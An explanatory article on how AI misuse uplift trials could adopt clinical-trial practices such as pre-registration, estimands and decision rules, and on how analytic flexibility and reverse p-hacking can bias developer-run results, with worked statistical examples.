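# Pre-registered analysis plans and decision rules for AI misuse uplift studies

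## What an uplift study measures and which decisions rest on it

Companies that build large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as Claude and ChatGPT, test new models for dangerous abilities before releasing them. Among other things, they test whether a model could aid misuse, for example by helping a person with little training get further towards building a biological weapon or breaking into someone else's computer network. *Uplift* is how much access to an AI model improves people's performance over what they could do without it. An *uplift study* is an experiment that measures this improvement.

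Uplift study results inform decisions about releasing models. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon have each published a *safety framework*, a policy specifying which capabilities require which safeguards. A framework sets *capability thresholds*, levels of dangerous capability at which the developer must have stronger safeguards. An uplift study is one way to find out whether a model has reached a threshold. Drug regulators rely on clinical trials for decisions of comparable weight, and they expect those running a trial to write down much of the plan before any data exist. Whether uplift studies need the same discipline depends largely on how reliable their results are and who uses them to make decisions.

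### Two arms and a primary outcome

Exams can show what a model knows but not what a person could do with its help, so some developers also run trials with people. *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) defines these trials as comparisons between people who have access to an AI system and a control group. Researchers usually assign participants to the two groups, or *arms*, at random. This spreads talent, patience and earlier experience roughly evenly between the arms, so a difference in results larger than chance would produce suggests that access to the model caused it.

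Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) describes uplift trials in which participants had up to two days to write a plan for a hypothetical weapons project. The control group had basic internet resources. The other group also had a version of Claude without its safeguards, to find the most the model could contribute. Biodefence experts then graded the plans against a rubric.

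Uplift is measured relative to what the control arm may use, so a 20-point uplift over a search engine is a different finding from a 20-point uplift over a human expert. Paskov and colleagues found that some studies allow the control arm only basic search and tools without AI. Others give it human experts or other software.

A trial also needs an outcome to measure, which can be a yes-or-no success or a grader's score, and many trials record several. In *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues (2026) gave 157 people a set of hacking challenges. They reported completion of the whole challenge, progress on its early questions, and speed, with separate figures for novices and for technically trained participants. With that many results, some will look more alarming than others, so researchers name a *primary outcome*,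 the one measure on which the study's main conclusion rests.

Suppose 110 people take part in a trial, 55 with the model and 55 without it, and the primary outcome is whether they complete a task. Eleven people succeed without the model (20%) and 22 succeed with it (40%). The difference in success rates is 20 percentage points. The *risk ratio*, which is the success rate with the model divided by the success rate without it, is 2. These two measures can give different impressions of the uplift. A rise from 1% to 2% also has a risk ratio of 2, but the difference is only one percentage point, and how concerning that increase is depends on how many people might attempt the task.

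Published studies report uplift both as a difference and as a ratio. Aguirre and colleagues report an uplift of 18 percentage points for novices on the easiest of their three challenges, against 5 for technical participants. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), a study of biology tasks done at a computer, reports that novices with language models were 4.16 times more accurate than novices with the internet alone. Converting between the two forms requires knowing how well the control arm did.

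### Chance, precision and power

Even if the model had no effect, random assignment could produce a gap between the arms, because one arm might happen to get more skilled people. The *p-value* is the probability of a gap at least as large as the one observed if the model had no effect. In the example it is about 0.02. By convention, researchers call a result *statistically significant* when the p-value is below 0.05. The p-value is not the probability that the model has no effect, though people often read it that way.

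A *95% confidence interval* is a range of values for the uplift that fit the data reasonably well. If researchers calculated such an interval in each of many studies, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true value. In the example, the interval runs from about 3 to 37 percentage points, or from about 1.1 to 3.7 as a risk ratio. The trial therefore gives fairly good evidence that the model helps, but only rather poor evidence of how much it helps. In the computer-based biology study, the ratio of 4.16 has an interval from 2.63 to 6.87. The size of that effect is also uncertain, but the whole interval is well above 1, the value that would mean no effect.

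*Power* is the probability that a study detects an effect of a given size if that effect exists. Detecting an effect normally means reaching statistical significance. If the true success rates were 20% without the model and 40% with it, a trial with 55 people in each arm would have a power of about 63%, so it would miss the effect more than a third of the time. If the model raised success only from 20% to 30%, the power would fall to about 23%, and the researchers would need nearly 600 participants in total to reach 80%, a common target.

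An uplift trial that is too small can fail to show that a developer's model is dangerous, and a hurried reader may take that result as reassurance. In drug trials, the company normally loses if its trial is too small to show that its drug works. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) recounts an early trial by the research organisation RAND in which 15 teams planned attacks with or without a language model. The p-value for the difference was 0.64, but 15 teams are too few to rule out a moderate uplift. Anthropic interpreted its own eight-person laboratory pilot cautiously. It saw no uplift, noted that participants in both arms had done surprisingly well, and concluded that the pilot was not strong evidence either way.

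Larger trials take time that developers may not have. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), a report on a pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory, warns that such studies are hard to do well and can take months to plan and run. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a 153-person laboratory trial that ran from June to August 2025. By the time the paper appeared the following February, developers had released newer models.

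### From the trial to the release

Before a model is released, someone has to choose a task that stands in for the feared misuse and an outcome to measure, estimate the uplift, compare the estimate with a capability threshold, and decide which safeguards the model needs.

The trial that Gupta and colleagues ran for Amazon covers each step from setting criteria to judging whether uplift was material. Members of Amazon's responsible-AI team and specialists from the outside firm Nemesys Insights drew up the criteria, partly from safety frameworks that developers had already published. The 527 participants, who had no expert training, wrote plans in four weapons domains with or without a model that Amazon had not yet released. Experts scored the plans without knowing which arm each came from. Uplift on a measure counted as material if the difference between arms was statistically significant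 after correction for multiple comparisons and was at least 10% of the measure's range. Both conditions had to hold for plans written from scratch and for plans that participants revised with the model's help.

Only one of the four domains, the radiological, met the criteria. Amazon added training data aimed at the problem, updated its content filter and retested under the same framework, and the altered model no longer exceeded the thresholds. Amazon's trial had produced a result against its own model, which counts in the trial's favour. Gupta and colleagues say that criteria should be set before data collection, to prevent rationalisation afterwards, and they describe theirs as pre-specified. But the same paper reports the criteria, the initial result, the changes and the retest, so an outsider cannot confirm from it alone that the criteria came first.

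Anthropic's procedure leaves more to judgement. According to its system card for Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026), in-house experts document their findings, colleagues comment, and a company official, the Responsible Scaling Officer, makes the final decision. (A system card, or model card, is a developer's report on its tests of a new model.) Uplift trials are one input, alongside automated tests and red teaming, in which experts try to get dangerous help from the model. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) adds that the company ran most of the evaluations itself and may skip uplift trials for models that do not advance the frontier of capability.

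It also shows that a trial may only loosely determine the verdict on a model. Anthropic says there that it is difficult to be fully confident whether a model passes its threshold for help with known chemical and biological weapons. It treats the model as if it does and applies the safeguards. When the safeguards are in place anyway, the company may spend less time discussing whether a model has passed the threshold. An uplift estimate probably matters most when a developer wants to claim that a model falls short of a threshold and can be released with lighter safeguards.

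The decision that follows an uplift study is seldom a plain yes or no. For example, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes how Anthropic released one underlying model in two forms in November 2026. Fable 5.2 has strong biology and cybersecurity safeguards and is open to all users, while organisations have to apply for access to Mythos 5.2.

The developer often designs the trial, analyses it, sets the threshold and gains from the release, so the party interpreting the result often has the most to gain from a favourable reading. The developer can also change the threshold. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists an updated threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons among the changes to the company's policy. None of this shows that a developer has misread a result, and Amazon and Anthropic both added safeguards in the cases above.

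In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, compared seven developers and credited only Anthropic with a human uplift trial. Contractors supplied the participants for that trial, in groups of 8 to 10, and the consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. Outside grading protects the scores from the developer's bias, but the developer still decides what the scores mean for release.

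Organizations outside the AI companies can also run trials. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, commissioned RAND to run the hacking study by Aguirre and colleagues, which tested models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Most of its estimates for completing a whole attack were not statistically significant. The models also refused requests from half the participants with AI access. Anthropic had tried to prevent such refusals in its own trials by switching off the safeguards. Researchers who cannot do that may measure how much a model helps with its safeguards on, rather than how much it could help without them.

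### What practitioners say about the field

Most of what outsiders know about how these studies run in practice comes from Paskov and colleagues, a team led from RAND. They approached 53 experts, interviewed 16 in July and August 2025, and published the results in March 2026. The interviews covered 16 studies, all but one of them randomised trials. Six dealt mainly with biology, and seven examined worst-case misuse in some way. Participant numbers ranged from under 20 to nearly 5,000, with a median of 110, so the example above, which had a 63% chance of detecting a doubling, is the size of a typical study. With 110 participants, trials that use graded scores can be more sensitive than trials that count successes, but small effects are still hard to detect.

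Of the 16 studies, nine had been published, four were under review, and three were not expected to be published, for proprietary or security reasons. The count is weak evidence of how many trials stay unpublished inside companies, because only one interviewee worked at an AI company, despite several attempts to recruit more.

Published results can also be unclear. One expert complained that model cards often make it "very difficult to know what was actually done", such as whether participants had a day or a week, and whether they took a multiple-choice exam or worked through an intensive planning exercise. Readers who don't know what the task was can't judge whether the measured outcome suited it.

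Other difficulties arise during a trial. A control participant can open a chatbot in another browser tab. A developer can update the model halfway through without telling the researchers. Participants know whether they have AI help, which may change how hard they try. Each of these problems leaves the analyst with a choice, such as whether to drop a control participant who used a chatbot. An analyst who has already compared the arms knows which choice would raise the measured uplift and which would lower it.

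### Outcomes, analyses and the decision rule

Researchers can make such choices in advance. *Preregistration* means depositing a dated study plan before data collection, in a place where nobody can change it unnoticed. These plans vary in how much they cover.

In the 110-person example, a plan that fixes the outcomes would specify what counts as completing the task, who judges it, how long participants have, and that the primary outcome is completion, not speed.

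A *statistical analysis plan* separately specifies how the analysts will turn raw records into an estimate. It covers how they will handle dropouts and control participants who used a chatbot, whether the headline figure is a difference or a ratio, and which test they will run. Two teams with the same records and analysis plan should arrive at the same number.

Readers could still disagree about what the number means. Suppose a safety framework requires stronger safeguards once a model gives "significant" help, and the trial finds the 20-point uplift with an interval from 3 to 37. One reader could say that the model has crossed the threshold because the interval excludes zero. Another could answer that 3 points would hardly be significant help, so the trial has left the question open. A *decision rule* states, before the result is known, which results would show that the model has crossed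 the threshold, which would show that it hasn't, and which would leave the question open. One of the practitioners whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed suggested a step in this direction, which was for researchers to register in advance what they expect their results to imply for the real world. Without a decision rule, the developer can choose what "significant" means after seeing the estimate, even if the study's outcome and analysis were registered.

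## What clinical trials fix before the data come in

A drug trial's *sponsor*, the company or institution responsible for it, may make commitments in as many as four documents before anyone knows the result, and it reports on the trial in a fifth. Researchers often talk about "clinical trial registration" as though it were a single step.

| Document | What it fixes | When | Who sees it | Who enforces it |
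|---|---|---|---|---|
| Registry entry | The arms, the planned number of participants, the primary outcome and its time point | Around the start of enrolment | The public | Medical journals and, for trials that the law covers, the US government |
| Protocol | The whole design, from who may take part to the main statistical methods | Before enrolment, with dated changes later | Ethics committee, funders and regulator; the public if the sponsor publishes it | The ethics committee |
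| Statistical analysis plan | The exact calculation for each outcome | Before unblinding, and preferably before data collection | The trial team and the regulator; the public if the sponsor publishes it | The regulator, when it reviews the results |
| Results report | Nothing in advance; it records what the researchers did and found | After the trial | The public | Medical journals and, for results in the registry, the US government |
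| Agreement with the regulator | The design, size, outcomes and analyses that could support approval | Before the trial starts | The sponsor and the regulator | Both parties, under US law |

### How registration became compulsory

The US Congress ordered a public registry of clinical trials in the Food and Drug Administration Modernization Act of 1997. According to Sheehan (2008), *Clinical Trials Registration and Results Reporting*, the law covered drug trials for serious and life-threatening conditions, and sponsors had 21 days after the protocol was approved to submit their information. The National Library of Medicine launched the registry, ClinicalTrials.gov, in February 2000.

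Sponsors gained another reason to register their trials in 2004, when the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors made registration a condition of publication for all types of clinical trial. The policy took effect in 2005, according to the National Library of Medicine's *ClinicalTrials.gov registered studies line graph*.

A second US law, enacted in September 2007, extended the duty to more trials and required sponsors to report results too. *ClinicalTrials.gov Background* explains that the law also set penalties for failing to do either. Results are due 12 months after the primary completion date, roughly when the researchers collect the last participant's primary outcome.

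These rules put little pressure on AI developers. The US laws concern medical products, and a journal's refusal to publish matters little to a company that reports its uplift trials in its own system cards. A developer can register a trial voluntarily, but it faces no comparable penalty if it doesn't.

### Protocols, analysis plans and reports

A registry entry is short, and most of the detail is in the protocol. The *SPIRIT 2025 statement* (Chan, Boutron and colleagues, 2025) lists 34 items that the protocol of a randomised trial should cover. For each outcome, researchers should specify four things, any of which would change the resulting number: the measurement, the form in which they will analyse it, how they will combine it across participants, and the time point. In an uplift trial with graded plans, they might specify an expert's rubric score, analysed as the final score rather than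 the gain since the first draft, averaged within each arm, and measured at the end of the second day.

An ethics committee has to approve the full protocol before the first participant enrols, and each later version should include the date and description of every change. SPIRIT is a standard for describing trials rather than designing them, and Chan and colleagues point out that researchers could address every item in the protocol of a badly designed trial by fully describing its flaws. They also report that many protocols omit important elements, including the primary outcome.

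The companion standard, CONSORT, dates from 1996 and covers the report that researchers publish after the trial. *CONSORT 2025 statement* (Hopewell, Chan and colleagues, 2025) sets out the current 30 items. Authors should disclose important changes made after the trial began, including any outcomes or analyses they had not specified in advance, and say where readers can find the protocol and statistical analysis plan. For yes-or-no outcomes, they should report both the absolute and the relative effect. Under this rule, a developer that reported a doubling of success would also have to report the absolute change, such as a rise from 1% to 2%.

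Adherence to CONSORT depends largely on journals. Hopewell and colleagues cite a review of 16,604 trials, in which journals that endorsed CONSORT published more complete reports on 25 of 27 checklist items. They add that this doesn't prove endorsement caused the difference, since better journals may be more likely to endorse CONSORT.

The statistical analysis plan has its own standard, E9, from the International Council for Harmonisation, through which drug regulators and companies agree on common rules. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) issued it as *E9 Statistical Principles for Clinical Trials* (1998). ECRIN's *ICH Statistical Principles for clinical trials E9* lists the blind review of data and the completion of the analysis plan among the subjects in its summary. In a blind review, analysts inspect the data without knowing who received which treatment, so they can decide how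 to handle a garbled record, for example, before they know which decision would favour the drug.

In medicine, an analysis can count as prespecified even if the analysts settled it after some of the data had come in, provided they had not yet compared the arms. Uplift researchers could do the same, because although participants know whether they have a model to help them, the statistician can work from a file that hides which arm is which. This protection is weaker if the file also contains chat logs or anything else that reveals the arm.

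### When a participant drops out

Even a detailed analysis plan can leave unclear exactly what a study is measuring. An addendum to E9, published by the FDA as *E9(R1) Statistical Principles for Clinical Trials* (2021), addresses this by introducing the *estimand*, the precise quantity a study sets out to estimate. To define one, researchers specify the treatments they are comparing, the population, the outcome for each participant and the summary that compares the arms, such as a difference in success rates. They also specify how they will treat events that disturb the comparison.

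A participant in the model arm of an uplift trial might lose patience with the model on the first day and either carry on with a search engine or go home. Both would ordinarily be called dropping out, but they raise different statistical problems. If she carries on, she still produces a result, and the analysts have to decide whether it helps answer the study's question. The addendum calls her decision to stop using the model an *intercurrent event*, meaning one that happens after treatment starts and affects what a measurement means or whether it exists. If she goes home and hands in nothing, her result is missing, and the analysts have to make an assumption about it.

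The addendum describes five strategies for intercurrent events. The 110-person example, in which 22 of 55 people succeeded with the model and 11 of 55 (20%) without it, illustrates their effect. Suppose ten people in the model arm stopped using the model on the first day, and three of them later completed the task with a search engine. The other 19 successes then came from the 45 people who kept using the model.

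| Strategy | What the estimate then describes | Success with the model | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment policy | The effect of giving people the model, whether or not they keep using it | 22 of 55 (40%) | 20 points |
| Composite variable | The effect when abandoning the model counts as failure | 19 of 55 (35%) | 15 points |
| While on treatment | The effect on what people achieve before they abandon the model | 19 of 55 (35%) | 15 points |
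| Hypothetical | The effect if nobody had abandoned the model | About 42%, if the ten would have done as well as the other 45 | 22 points |
| Principal stratum | The effect among people who would keep using the model if they had it | 19 of 45 (42%) | Unclear, because nobody knows which control participants belong in the comparison |

The p-value is about 0.02 with the treatment policy strategy, as before, but about 0.09 with the composite strategy, which is not statistically significant. An analyst who chose the strategy after seeing these figures could therefore choose whether the result was significant.

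The right strategy for an uplift trial depends on what the developer wants to know. The treatment policy strategy estimates what would happen if people gained access to the model, and it needs the fewest assumptions when everyone stays to the end. But a person determined to cause harm might persist longer than a paid volunteer, in which case the hypothetical strategy comes closer to measuring the risk that concerns the developer. The composite strategy seems a poor fit, since someone can give up on a chatbot and still complete the task.

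The treatment policy strategy also has a weakness, which the FDA warns about for trials that aim to show that one treatment is no worse than another. When patients stop their treatment or take something else, the two arms can look more alike for reasons unrelated to the treatments themselves. In an uplift trial, control participants who secretly use a chatbot and model-arm participants who stop using theirs would both tend to pull the measured uplift towards zero. This would help a developer hoping to show that its model adds little.

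Missing results need a separate plan. If five people in the model arm went home and 22 of the remaining 50 succeeded, the uplift would be 20 points if the analysts counted the five as failures, 24 if they left them out, and 29 if they counted them as successes. The addendum recommends planning a *sensitivity analysis* in advance to see how far the conclusion depends on such assumptions. It also recommends recording why people leave, since someone who goes home because the model was useless, unlike someone with a migraine, has provided evidence about the model.

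Statisticians are still working out whether an estimand must name every conceivable intercurrent event or only the most relevant ones, a question EIWG's *Questions to ICH E9 WG* raised in December 2025. Uplift researchers will have to draw up their own list either way, because events such as a model's refusal to help have no close medical equivalent.

### Why registration leaves the verdict open

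A registry entry specifies the primary outcome but not the result that would cross a capability threshold. Two developers could therefore register identical trials, both find the 20-point uplift with its interval from 3 to 37, and disagree about whether it crosses the threshold, without either departing from its entry.

A SPIRIT protocol wouldn't necessarily prevent this. The items closest to a decision rule cover whether the trial aims to show a difference or the absence of one, and the assumptions behind the sample size, which often show how large an effect the researchers wanted to detect. Researchers must also explain any rules for stopping the trial early and name who would make that decision. But no item requires them to say which results would lead to which verdict on the product.

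This gap is tolerable in drug trials because the FDA reviews the data and decides whether to approve the drug, however generously the sponsor interprets the results. In an uplift trial, the developer usually both interprets the result and decides whether to release the model, so the same gap is serious.

### Agreeing on the evidence with the regulator

The closest precedent for a decision rule is the Special Protocol Assessment, which Congress created in the same 1997 law as the registry. Before a trial starts, a sponsor can ask the FDA to agree that the trial's design and size are adequate for a study that could support approval. The FDA's *Special Protocol Assessment* (2018) sets out the procedure.

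The sponsor normally meets the FDA first, then submits a single protocol with its planned statistical analysis and a list of specific questions. It must justify its primary and secondary outcomes and explain how it will limit false positives and handle missing data. If the trial aims to show that a drug is no worse than an existing one, the sponsor must also justify its margin, the largest shortfall that would still be acceptable. The FDA aims to reply within 45 days, or later if it needs outside advice. It doesn't accept trials that have already begun enrolling.

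The reply is a letter recording where the two sides agree and disagree. A sponsor that fails to get an agreement can revise the protocol, ask for a meeting, or run the trial anyway and accept the risk when it applies for approval.

An agreement mainly constrains the FDA. Once the trial has started, the agency cannot change its position on the critical design elements unless the sponsor consents in writing or a serious scientific problem comes to light that bears directly on whether the drug is safe or works. If the sponsor changes an outcome or the study population without the FDA's consent, the agency is no longer bound. The agreement settles in advance what kind of trial would count as adequate evidence, but it is not a full decision rule. It doesn't guarantee approval, because the FDA still weighs the whole application, including evidence from outside the trial.

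The FDA gives four examples of issues that could justify withdrawing an agreement:

- new data cast doubt on whether the agreed outcome matters to patients
- a safety concern emerges about the drug or others of its type
- medical understanding of how to diagnose or manage the disease shifts fundamentally
- the sponsor's original submission turns out to contain false statements or to omit relevant facts, in a way that undermines the design or the protection of participants

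Before withdrawing an agreement, the agency must notify the sponsor in writing, explain its reasons and offer a meeting. Between 1997 and 2016, its drug centre made more than 1,000 agreements and withdrew fewer than 1% of them.

Even so, the withdrawals caused resentment. FDA Law Blog's *FDA Revises Guidance on Special Protocol Assessments, Attempts to Reduce Uncertainty* argues that each one makes the process less valuable, particularly when the study is complete or nearly so. The FDA withdrew its agreement on the drug company Amarin's ANCHOR study, for example. The trade publication Pink Sheet later reported that the agency did so because it no longer accepted lower triglycerides, a type of fat in the blood, as a stand-in for lower cardiovascular risk. Uplift trials also rely on stand-ins, since nobody can measure completed attacks, and researchers may likewise learn that success at a chosen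 task is a poor indicator of the danger.

### How far the comparison holds for uplift trials

The case for borrowing medicine's statistical methods is fairly strong. Uplift trials and drug trials both compare randomised arms, lose participants, and produce several outcomes from which a sponsor with a stake in the result could choose. Estimands and analysis plans carry over with little change. The Special Protocol Assessment also shows that a sponsor can commit to a plan with an outside body without publishing it, because the FDA protects trade secrets in the submissions.

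The institutions behind clinical trials carry over less well to AI uplift studies. Kelly, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) observe in *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* that even the versions of SPIRIT and CONSORT for medical AI assume established regulatory oversight. Uplift trials have no licensing regulator with a settled standard of evidence. An agreement like the FDA's reassures a sponsor that the regulator won't change its requirements later. In AI, the developer usually sets the requirements, and if it promised only itself not to change them, it could easily drop that promise.

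Researchers also have not settled on a standard that a regulator could adopt. Kelly and colleagues propose 33 guidelines for trials of this kind, one of which sets the p-value threshold for a novel causal claim at 0.005. Taken as a single comparison, the 20-point uplift in the 110-person example would meet the size and significance conditions in Amazon's trial but not the 0.005 threshold.

A stricter significance threshold isn't necessarily safer. Requiring a p-value below 0.005 would protect developers against false alarms, but it would cut that trial's power to detect a rise from 20% to 40% from about 63% to about 30%, so researchers would miss a doubling of the success rate more than two-thirds of the time. Drug regulators require strong evidence of benefit because a false claim puts an ineffective drug on the market, but in an uplift trial the more dangerous mistake may be to overlook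 a real effect.

The other large difference is that AI models change faster than drugs. A drug's active ingredient normally stays the same during a trial and after approval, whereas an AI developer may release several models in the time it takes to run and publish one uplift trial. A 45-day review for each model would take up much of the period in which the results were useful. The FDA faces a milder form of this problem with diagnostic devices that companies develop alongside a drug. If a company changes such a device after the trial has begun, and the change makes the results harder to interpret, the FDA may treat it as grounds for reopening the agreement. AI developers update their models so often that they would repeatedly trigger a similar clause.

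A developer could avoid some of this by agreeing on a protocol and decision rule for each capability threshold and reusing them for successive models. Amazon did something similar on a small scale when it retested its altered model under the same framework. The developer would still need to revise the control arm regularly, because the tools people can use without the new model also keep improving.

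## How a finished study can be reinterpreted

If nobody has fixed a plan in advance, the analysts of an uplift trial make most of their decisions after data collection ends. They can decide which outcome to treat as primary, whom to exclude, which statistical test to run, whether to correct for running several, whether to report novices and experts separately, and how to word the conclusion. If results come in gradually, they can also decide when to stop the trial. Statisticians call this room for choice *analytic flexibility*.

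In the 110-person example, 22 of 55 people succeeded with the model and 11 of 55 without it. Each row of this table changes only one decision.

| Change to the analysis | What the analysts could say for it | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 0.02 |
| Use Fisher's exact test | It suits small samples | 0.04 |
| Exclude three people who succeeded with the model and turn out to have laboratory experience | The study was about novices | 0.06 |
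| Correct for three outcomes: completion, early progress and speed | The trial recorded all three | 0.07 |
| Analyse students and experts separately, with half the participants and the same success rates in each group | The two groups pose different risks | 0.11 in each group |
| Exclude three people who succeeded in the control arm and turn out to have used a chatbot | They broke the rules | 0.005 |

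Any of these analyses would look respectable in a published report. Three of them make a significant result non-significant, and the last makes the result about as strong as the strictest guidelines recommend. The correction for three outcomes is the *Bonferroni correction*, which multiplies each p-value by the number of tests or, equivalently, divides the 5% threshold by that number.

Choosing when to stop a study can bias its result in either direction. An analyst who runs a test after each fifth of the participants, and stops at the first p-value below 0.05, has about a 14% chance of a false positive instead of 5%. Someone hoping to find no effect could end the trial early. With 55 participants instead of 110, the power to detect a rise from 20% to 40% falls from 63% to about 36%.

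People who agree on a study's numbers can still describe them differently. "People with the model succeeded twice as often" and "the true uplift may be as small as 3 percentage points" both accurately describe the same trial. A developer that runs several kinds of test can also disregard one, for instance because its models now score near the maximum on it.

### Reinterpretation without bad faith

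An analyst can reinterpret a finished study deliberately, by running twenty analyses and reporting the one whose result she prefers. When the aim is a significant result, researchers call this *p-hacking*. But she can introduce much the same bias while running only one analysis. Suppose she expected no uplift, sees 22 successes in the model arm, and checks who succeeded. She finds three people with laboratory experience and reasonably excludes them. She would have had no reason to check if only 12 people had succeeded.

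*Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) calls this problem the "garden of forking paths", a term from the statisticians Andrew Gelman and Eric Loken. It is hard to detect by questioning the analyst, because she can truthfully say she tried only one analysis.

*Unlucky Number 13?* (Hassler and Pohle, 2020) uses the German lottery to show how the choice of analysis can change a result. In 4,337 games, 13 came up 471 times, against about 531 expected. A test of whether 13 is unlucky gives a p-value of 0.003. But Hassler and Pohle picked 13 because it came up least often, and allowing for that raises the p-value to 0.12. A lottery operator might prefer other tests. Testing all 49 numbers together gives 0.09, adding the bonus balls gives between 0.11 and 0.13, and testing the bonus balls alone gives 0.45. The operator could defend that last choice too, because the bonus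 balls are independent of one another and can be tested more simply.

Analysts with no stake in the answer also reach different results from the same data. Kelly and colleagues cite work by Aczel and colleagues (2026) on reanalyses of published studies in the social and behavioural sciences. About 74% of the reanalyses reached the same qualitative conclusion as the original, but only 34% came close to the original estimate. This matters for uplift studies because a verdict on a capability threshold may depend on the size of the uplift as well as whether there is any.

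### False alarms and missed effects

If a model has no effect, a single test at the 5% level has a 95% chance of correctly finding no effect. The chance that five independent tests all do so is 0.95⁵, or about 77%, which leaves a 23% chance of at least one false alarm. With ten tests the chance of a false alarm is about 40%, as *Study Designs and Statistical Analyses for Biomarker Research* calculates.

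The Bonferroni correction brings the risk of a false alarm back down, but it also makes the test miss more real effects. A two-sided test at the 5% level has 80% power when the true effect is about 2.8 *standard errors* from zero, a standard error being the typical size of the chance variation in the estimate. The estimate counts as significant if it is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. Correcting for ten comparisons lowers the significance threshold to 0.5%, which raises that cutoff to 2.81 standard errors. The true effect is now almost equal to the cutoff, so the test detects it only about half the time.

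A researcher who runs ten tests could report the strongest result without a correction if they want to find uplift, or correct for all ten if they would prefer to find none.

Convention doesn't settle whether to correct for multiple comparisons, because an analyst could cite respectable precedent for either choice. *Statistical Gems and Cautions From the Statistical Advisory Board* (2025), advice from a dental journal's statisticians, recommends choosing a single primary outcome and specifying any correction in the protocol. It also notes that critics consider the Bonferroni correction too conservative. *Prevalence of Multiplicity and Appropriate Adjustments Among Cardiovascular Randomized Clinical Trials* reports that 300 of the trials it reviewed made enough comparisons to need a correction, and 85 of those made one.

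Choosing which test to report can do more damage than correcting for multiple tests. Hassler and Pohle imagine three researchers checking whether stock returns follow a normal distribution. The first wants to find a publishable departure from it, the second is funded by a financial industry that would prefer not to find one, and the third has no preference. They can test for lopsidedness, for unusually frequent extreme values, or for both at once with a combined test. In simulated data with too many extreme values, the neutral researcher's combined test detected the problem 94% of the time. The first researcher, who secretly ran both separate tests and reported the stronger result, detected it 96% of the time. The second, who reported the weaker result, detected it only 27% of the time.

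The drop is so steep because the lopsidedness test is poorly suited to that kind of departure. Two similar tests would have produced a smaller gap. But the options in an uplift trial can differ just as much. For example, one might measure speed when the model mainly improves accuracy.

### When "no effect" is the convenient answer

Most of the literature on p-hacking assumes that researchers want to find an effect. Drug companies do when they test whether a drug works, and so do academics who want to publish. A developer testing its own model for dangerous uplift often has the opposite incentive, because a finding of "no significant uplift" supports a release with lighter safeguards. The developer is more like a company studying whether its product causes harm. Hassler and Pohle give the example of industry-influenced research on smoking and lung cancer.

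*Reverse p-hacking* means using analytic flexibility to turn an unwelcome significant result into a nonsignificant one. Chuard, Vrtílek and colleagues (2019) introduced the term in *Evidence that nonsignificant results are sometimes preferred* and looked for the practice in experiments on animal behaviour. Researchers who assign animals to groups at random often check whether the groups differ in traits such as body size, hoping to find no difference. Chance alone should produce a significant difference in at least 5% of papers, but only four of 250 papers (1.6%) reported one.

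*Selective Reporting of Placebo Tests in Top Economics Journals* (Dreber, Johannesson and Yang, 2023) found a similar shortfall in economics. Economists run placebo tests on a period or outcome where there should be no effect, to show that their method is sound. Across 377 papers, an average of 1.29% of these tests were significant in the same direction as the main result, about half the 2.5% expected by chance. Dreber and her colleagues registered their analysis plan before collecting the main data.

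Neither team observed anyone reworking an analysis. Chuard and colleagues thought it more likely that researchers had left out checks with unwelcome results, and they found no cluster of p-values just above 0.05. Both teams studied academics, for whom the worst consequence of such a result is trouble with a reviewer. The findings still make it hard to argue that bias always favours finding effects. Too few uplift trials have been published to run the same analysis on them.

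Drug regulators already treat tests for harm differently from tests for benefit. According to *Tree‐temporal scan statistics for safety signal detection in vaccine clinical trials*, the E9 guideline describes missed harms as the greater concern but still calls a correction for multiple tests useful. European guidance calls the correction counterproductive when the tests are meant to flag a possible risk. Benda (2017), in *Regulatory issues with multiplicity*, repeats that position and adds that failing to prove a harm does not show there is none.

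An uplift trial is more like these safety tests than like a test of whether a drug works. Kelly and colleagues justify their strict 0.005 threshold partly by arguing that false positives set bad precedents in a young field. That argument applies less well to a misuse study than to a claim that AI helps doctors or students.

### OpenAI's biological threat study

The best-known dispute over such a choice concerns OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation*, published on 31 January 2024, when GPT-4 was the company's most powerful model. The 100 participants were 50 biology experts with doctorates and professional laboratory experience and 50 students who had taken at least one university biology course. Half of each group used only the internet, and the other half also had GPT-4. The experts given GPT-4 used a research version that did not refuse dangerous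 questions. The students given GPT-4 used the standard version, and some spent time trying to get around its refusals.

Each participant attempted five written research tasks in a session of up to five hours. The biosecurity firm Gryphon Scientific designed the tasks and the scoring rubrics, and its experts graded the answers without knowing who had used the model. The study measured accuracy, completeness, innovation, time taken and how difficult participants found each task.

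Experts with GPT-4 scored an average of 0.88 points higher for accuracy on a ten-point scale, and students scored 0.25 points higher. Completeness rose by 0.82 points for experts and 0.41 for students. The other three measures showed no clear benefit. OpenAI tested each measure on each task in each group separately, applied a Bonferroni correction, and found nothing statistically significant. It disclosed in a footnote that the accuracy difference would have been significant if it had assessed only total accuracy and so made no correction.

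Five measures, five tasks and two groups make 50 comparisons. Correcting for all of them would require a p-value below 0.001. With 25 people in each arm, a one-sided test at the usual 5% level has 80% power only if the model raises scores by about 0.7 standard deviations, already a large effect. At the corrected 0.1% level, the required effect is more than a full standard deviation. OpenAI acknowledged that the study could detect only very large effects.

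Its summary nevertheless said that GPT-4 provides "at most a mild uplift". "At most" implies an upper limit, which a non-significant result from a small study can't establish, because ruling uplift out requires a different kind of decision rule. The press repeated the reassuring part. Anders (2024), in *GPT-4 only makes it slightly easier to create a bioweapon, OpenAI says*, called the finding "good news, sort of". OpenAI was less reassuring later in its report, where it interpreted the results to mean that the research version of GPT-4 may help experts find information about biological threats.

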